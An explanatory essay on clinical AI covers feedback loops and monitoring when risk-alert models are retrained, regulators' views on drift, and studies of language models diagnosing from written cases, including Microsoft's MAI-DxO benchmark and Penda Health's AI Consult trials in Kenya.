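When a trial randomises patients, doctors may carry habits from patients with alerts to patients without them. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested alerts for patients with acute kidney injury. Doctors could have learned from the alerts to stop certain drugs and then done the same for patients without alerts, which would have hidden the benefit. The researchers found no sign that the alerts' effect shrank over time or with the number of alerts a doctor had seen. The colonoscopy study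 raises the opposite worry, that doctors who rely on alerts look less carefully at patients without them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials that randomise caregivers instead of patients, so that some doctors have the model and others never see it. Such trials reduce both problems but need many doctors or wards.

Developers can also *drop the affected outcomes* before retraining. In Adam's simulation, removing every patient the model had flagged worked best. In the ward example, that would leave 800 patients, only 20 of whom deteriorated, and the new model would have almost no recent data on the people at greatest risk. Colacci and colleagues found that removing only the flagged patients who had stayed well may help. This keeps the recorded deteriorations, but in the ward example, all 40 remaining flagged patients would be ones who deteriorated. A model trained on these records might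 rank patients well while greatly overstating their risk. In the simulations by Vaid's team, dropping patients did not fully restore accuracy.

Developers could rely on records from before the model arrived, which its alerts can't have affected, but those records go out of date. A mixture of old and new records seems safer than new ones alone. Adam and colleagues found that retraining on only the latest year was among the worst methods when there was a feedback loop. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without simulating a feedback loop. They predicted weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. Models retrained on only the latest batch were less accurate and less stable than models retrained on all past data or a random sample of it. Retraining also reversed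 some patients' predictions, which the overall AUROC can hide.

*Causal adjustment* uses statistics instead of a trial to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. An analyst might compare similar flagged patients, some of whom doctors treated and some of whom they didn't. Feng and colleagues show in *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* that valid monitoring is possible under either of two assumptions. One is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable. The other is that any bias in whom doctors treat stays constant over time. Their method keeps a running total of the gaps between predicted and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

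Both assumptions are doubtful on a ward. A doctor who ignores an alert has often seen something reassuring at the bedside that isn't in the record, so the untreated patients were probably at lower risk to begin with. A change in staff or guidelines can also alter whom doctors treat. An earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), investigated how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it is getting worse. One likely reason is that if doctors treat everyone the model flags, no untreated patients remain for comparison. Withholding a few alerts at random would provide some, so the statistical method works best when combined with this experiment, even though the method was meant to replace it.

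### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly expect developers to monitor their models after approval. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. Developers have to provide evidence that a device performs as intended throughout its lifecycle. The group supports "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer states in advance how it may update a model. It also wants developers and regulators to assess any change in performance by its cause, speed, size and effect on patients.

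Asking why accuracy has changed is a useful step beyond tracking it. In one of the group's examples, a software update to mammography machines tripled the number of women an AI system recalled, although nobody had changed the AI system. The group's table of causes includes new equipment, different patients and revised definitions of disease, but it has no separate entry for a model's own effect on care.

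In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticised the FDA and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies recommended monitoring models after deployment, but they focused mainly on predictive performance, which can rise when a model harms patients and fall when it helps them. The researchers want regulators and hospitals to focus on changes in treatment and patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that simple comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment are also biased, so they prefer randomised trials.

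According to Bilionis and colleagues, few approved devices report any retraining after deployment, so for most of them the damage in these simulations remains a future risk. The risk is more immediate for hospitals that train models on their own records, as ESM v2's users do, because an earlier model's alerts may already have changed the care those records describe.

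## Language models that diagnose from written cases

Most of the systems described so far give one kind of answer, such as a risk of sepsis or a grade for a photograph of the retina. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on a vast amount of text and can read a patient's history, suggest diagnoses, ask questions and recommend tests without special training for any one disease. It might take over some of the steps a narrower classifier leaves to people.

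### How a published case becomes a test

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), had described the method.

The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or program being tested gets two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model marks the final answer, accepting it if it would lead to largely the same care as the correct diagnosis. The researchers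 also add up the price of the tests, which exposes any program that orders everything.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, gives the results of the *Science* study.

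| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Very hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians did much better once they could look things up. They got only 20% right in the 2025 study, which barred them from doing so partly because they might have found the published cases online. They were also generalists, and Nori and colleagues point out that a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also notes that the study did not test specialists working together. But the software's lead of 33 percentage points on the emergency cases is strong evidence that it reasons well from the information it gets.

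The 304 hard cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not use them to measure false alarms. False alarms matter because, as with sepsis alerts, even a low rate can make most warnings wrong when few patients have the disease. The emergency cases partly address this problem because, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (2026), they come from a database of American emergency department records.

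### The work inside a written case

One of the hard cases begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. The opening sentences also include "pulmonary opacities" on imaging and a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Somebody has already decided that he needs a scan and a blood test, and somebody has looked at the scan and described it in words.

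The rest of the file also depends on human work. When a program asks about the physical examination, the gatekeeper answers in clinical language because a clinician examined the patient and wrote down what seemed important. Whoever wrote the article then chose which findings to print. Doctors also had to reach a diagnosis to provide an answer for marking the program, so the test leaves out patients whose illness nobody explained.

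Another patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and gave the right diagnosis for $795. Its choice of question was impressive, but the gatekeeper answered from the patient's file. Nori and colleagues call the answer the patient's "confession", though a real patient might have denied drinking sanitiser.

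The gatekeeper also invents results when a program orders a test that the original doctors never did. In early trials it replied "not available" instead, which revealed that the doctors hadn't done that test. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, found none that leaked the diagnosis. Still, the model that invents the results has been given the diagnosis, so its results may fit the disease more closely than real ones, which are sometimes wrong or hard to interpret. This could be a mild form of the label leakage seen in sepsis models.

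In another *Science* paper from 2026, Brodeur and colleagues avoided invented results by testing OpenAI's o1 model on the real records of 76 emergency patients. According to a critique by allenlimd, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, o1 was right in 67% of cases at triage, when the records contained the least information, while two experienced physicians were right in 50% to 55%. In the critique, allenlimd argues that the software's advantage depends on how much information is in the record. He or she also objects to the *Science* paper's most quoted result, a score of 89% for the software and 34% for physicians on questions about managing patients, because the marking scheme rewarded long lists and did not penalise unnecessary tests.

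Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the software worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor who gives a second opinion from a record also lacks those cues, so the comparison is fair. But it covers only the work left after a colleague has seen the patient.

### When members of the public supply the history

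The gatekeeper understands every question and answers it accurately. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when an ordinary person has to describe the problem instead. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual source, such as a search engine.

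| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the comparison group on either question.

The transcripts show that many participants left out important details, especially in their first message, so the model was working from a less complete description than the one in the scenario. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. The models usually made more than one suggestion, many of them wrong, and participants had no good way to choose between them. A doctor who takes a history draws out the missing details and decides which possibility to take seriously.

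The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. Results with these simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare, which is a reason to be cautious about any test that uses simulated patients, including MAI-DxO's.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a script. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model that asks more questions, as MAI-DxO does, could recover many of the missing details. It would also have to present its conclusion so that a worried person can pick out the right advice, and testing that requires repeating the experiment with people.

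### Switching on a tool in Nairobi

Clinicians can give fuller descriptions than patients and can better judge the advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool for clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients there. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

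The tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes a section of the record. A green mark means no concerns and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can still ignore the advice. An earlier version worked only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. The study covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

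At first, Penda trained clinicians and switched the tool on. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether clinicians could see the alerts or the software only logged them in the background. Managers had checked the alerts and found them generally good, so they began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached the others and each clinician received a score showing how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

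| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the study can't isolate its effect because Penda also adjusted the alerts during the first month and cut the average response time to under three seconds. The two periods' confidence intervals overlap for diagnosis and treatment, and the reduction in testing errors was no larger with coaching. The fall in unresolved alerts is better evidence that clinicians had started to act on the advice.

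Some obstacles had little to do with the model. Clinicians often wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, which was too late for a warning about the prescription, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these ones.

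The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where a reminder to record a detail can remove an "error" without changing the patient's care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, about the same as for doctors classifying sepsis). When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance, and about three in five patients gave no answer.

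### The 2026 trial

A second study at Penda tested whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not gone away.

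Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, those with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401.

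The trial suggests that any benefit is probably small. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

Reviewers again found better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or malnourished children were referred to a nutritionist. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

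The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial resembles Penda's first month more than the coaching period. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool, which would make its effect look smaller. A trial that randomised both coaching and the software would show how much coaching matters. However, even the coached clinicians in the first study had no proven effect on how patients felt.

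### Do stronger models need people less?

There is good evidence for the view that these human dependencies are temporary because each generation of models takes over more of the work. With the same simple instructions, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the hard cases that Nori and colleagues used, and the newer o3 solved 78.6%. MAI-DxO also chooses its own questions and tests, whereas a sepsis model depends on the tests doctors order. In 2025, Tu and colleagues reported that a Google system called AMIE took histories by text chat from actors playing patients and made more accurate diagnoses than primary care doctors. The doctors weren't used to text chat, which probably held them back.

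Penda's software took over a smaller step when it began checking every visit automatically. Language models can also do some of the reviewing. When Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o3 the same form as the physician raters, the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

Another view is that the dependence on people moves to other steps. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the prompt. The diagnosis still depended on someone to measure and enter his heart rate, someone to listen to his chest, and a family willing to take him to a specialist.

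Microsoft's simulation also leaves out consent. A biopsy result arrives as soon as the program orders the biopsy, whereas on a ward someone has to explain the risks, and the patient may refuse or want to wait. Staff will need to have more of these conversations if software recommends more tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider discomfort, delays and whether a test is available.

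Both views seem right about different steps. Software is quickly taking over deciding what to ask and interpreting the answers, but, at least in these studies, this isn't happening with examining patients, getting their agreement and making sure they return. The Kenyan results suggest that a stronger model alone would have had a limited effect, since clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, even though experts considered them mostly sound. However, Njeri found the recommendations helpful only about half the time, and clinicians might pay more attention to a model that interrupted them less often with advice they didn't need.

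According to Park, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, though EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned. If patients answer the system's questions directly, the study can test whether software can take a history from someone who is frightened, confused or hiding something. If clinicians enter what they have already found, it will mainly test the reasoning MAI-DxO has already demonstrated.
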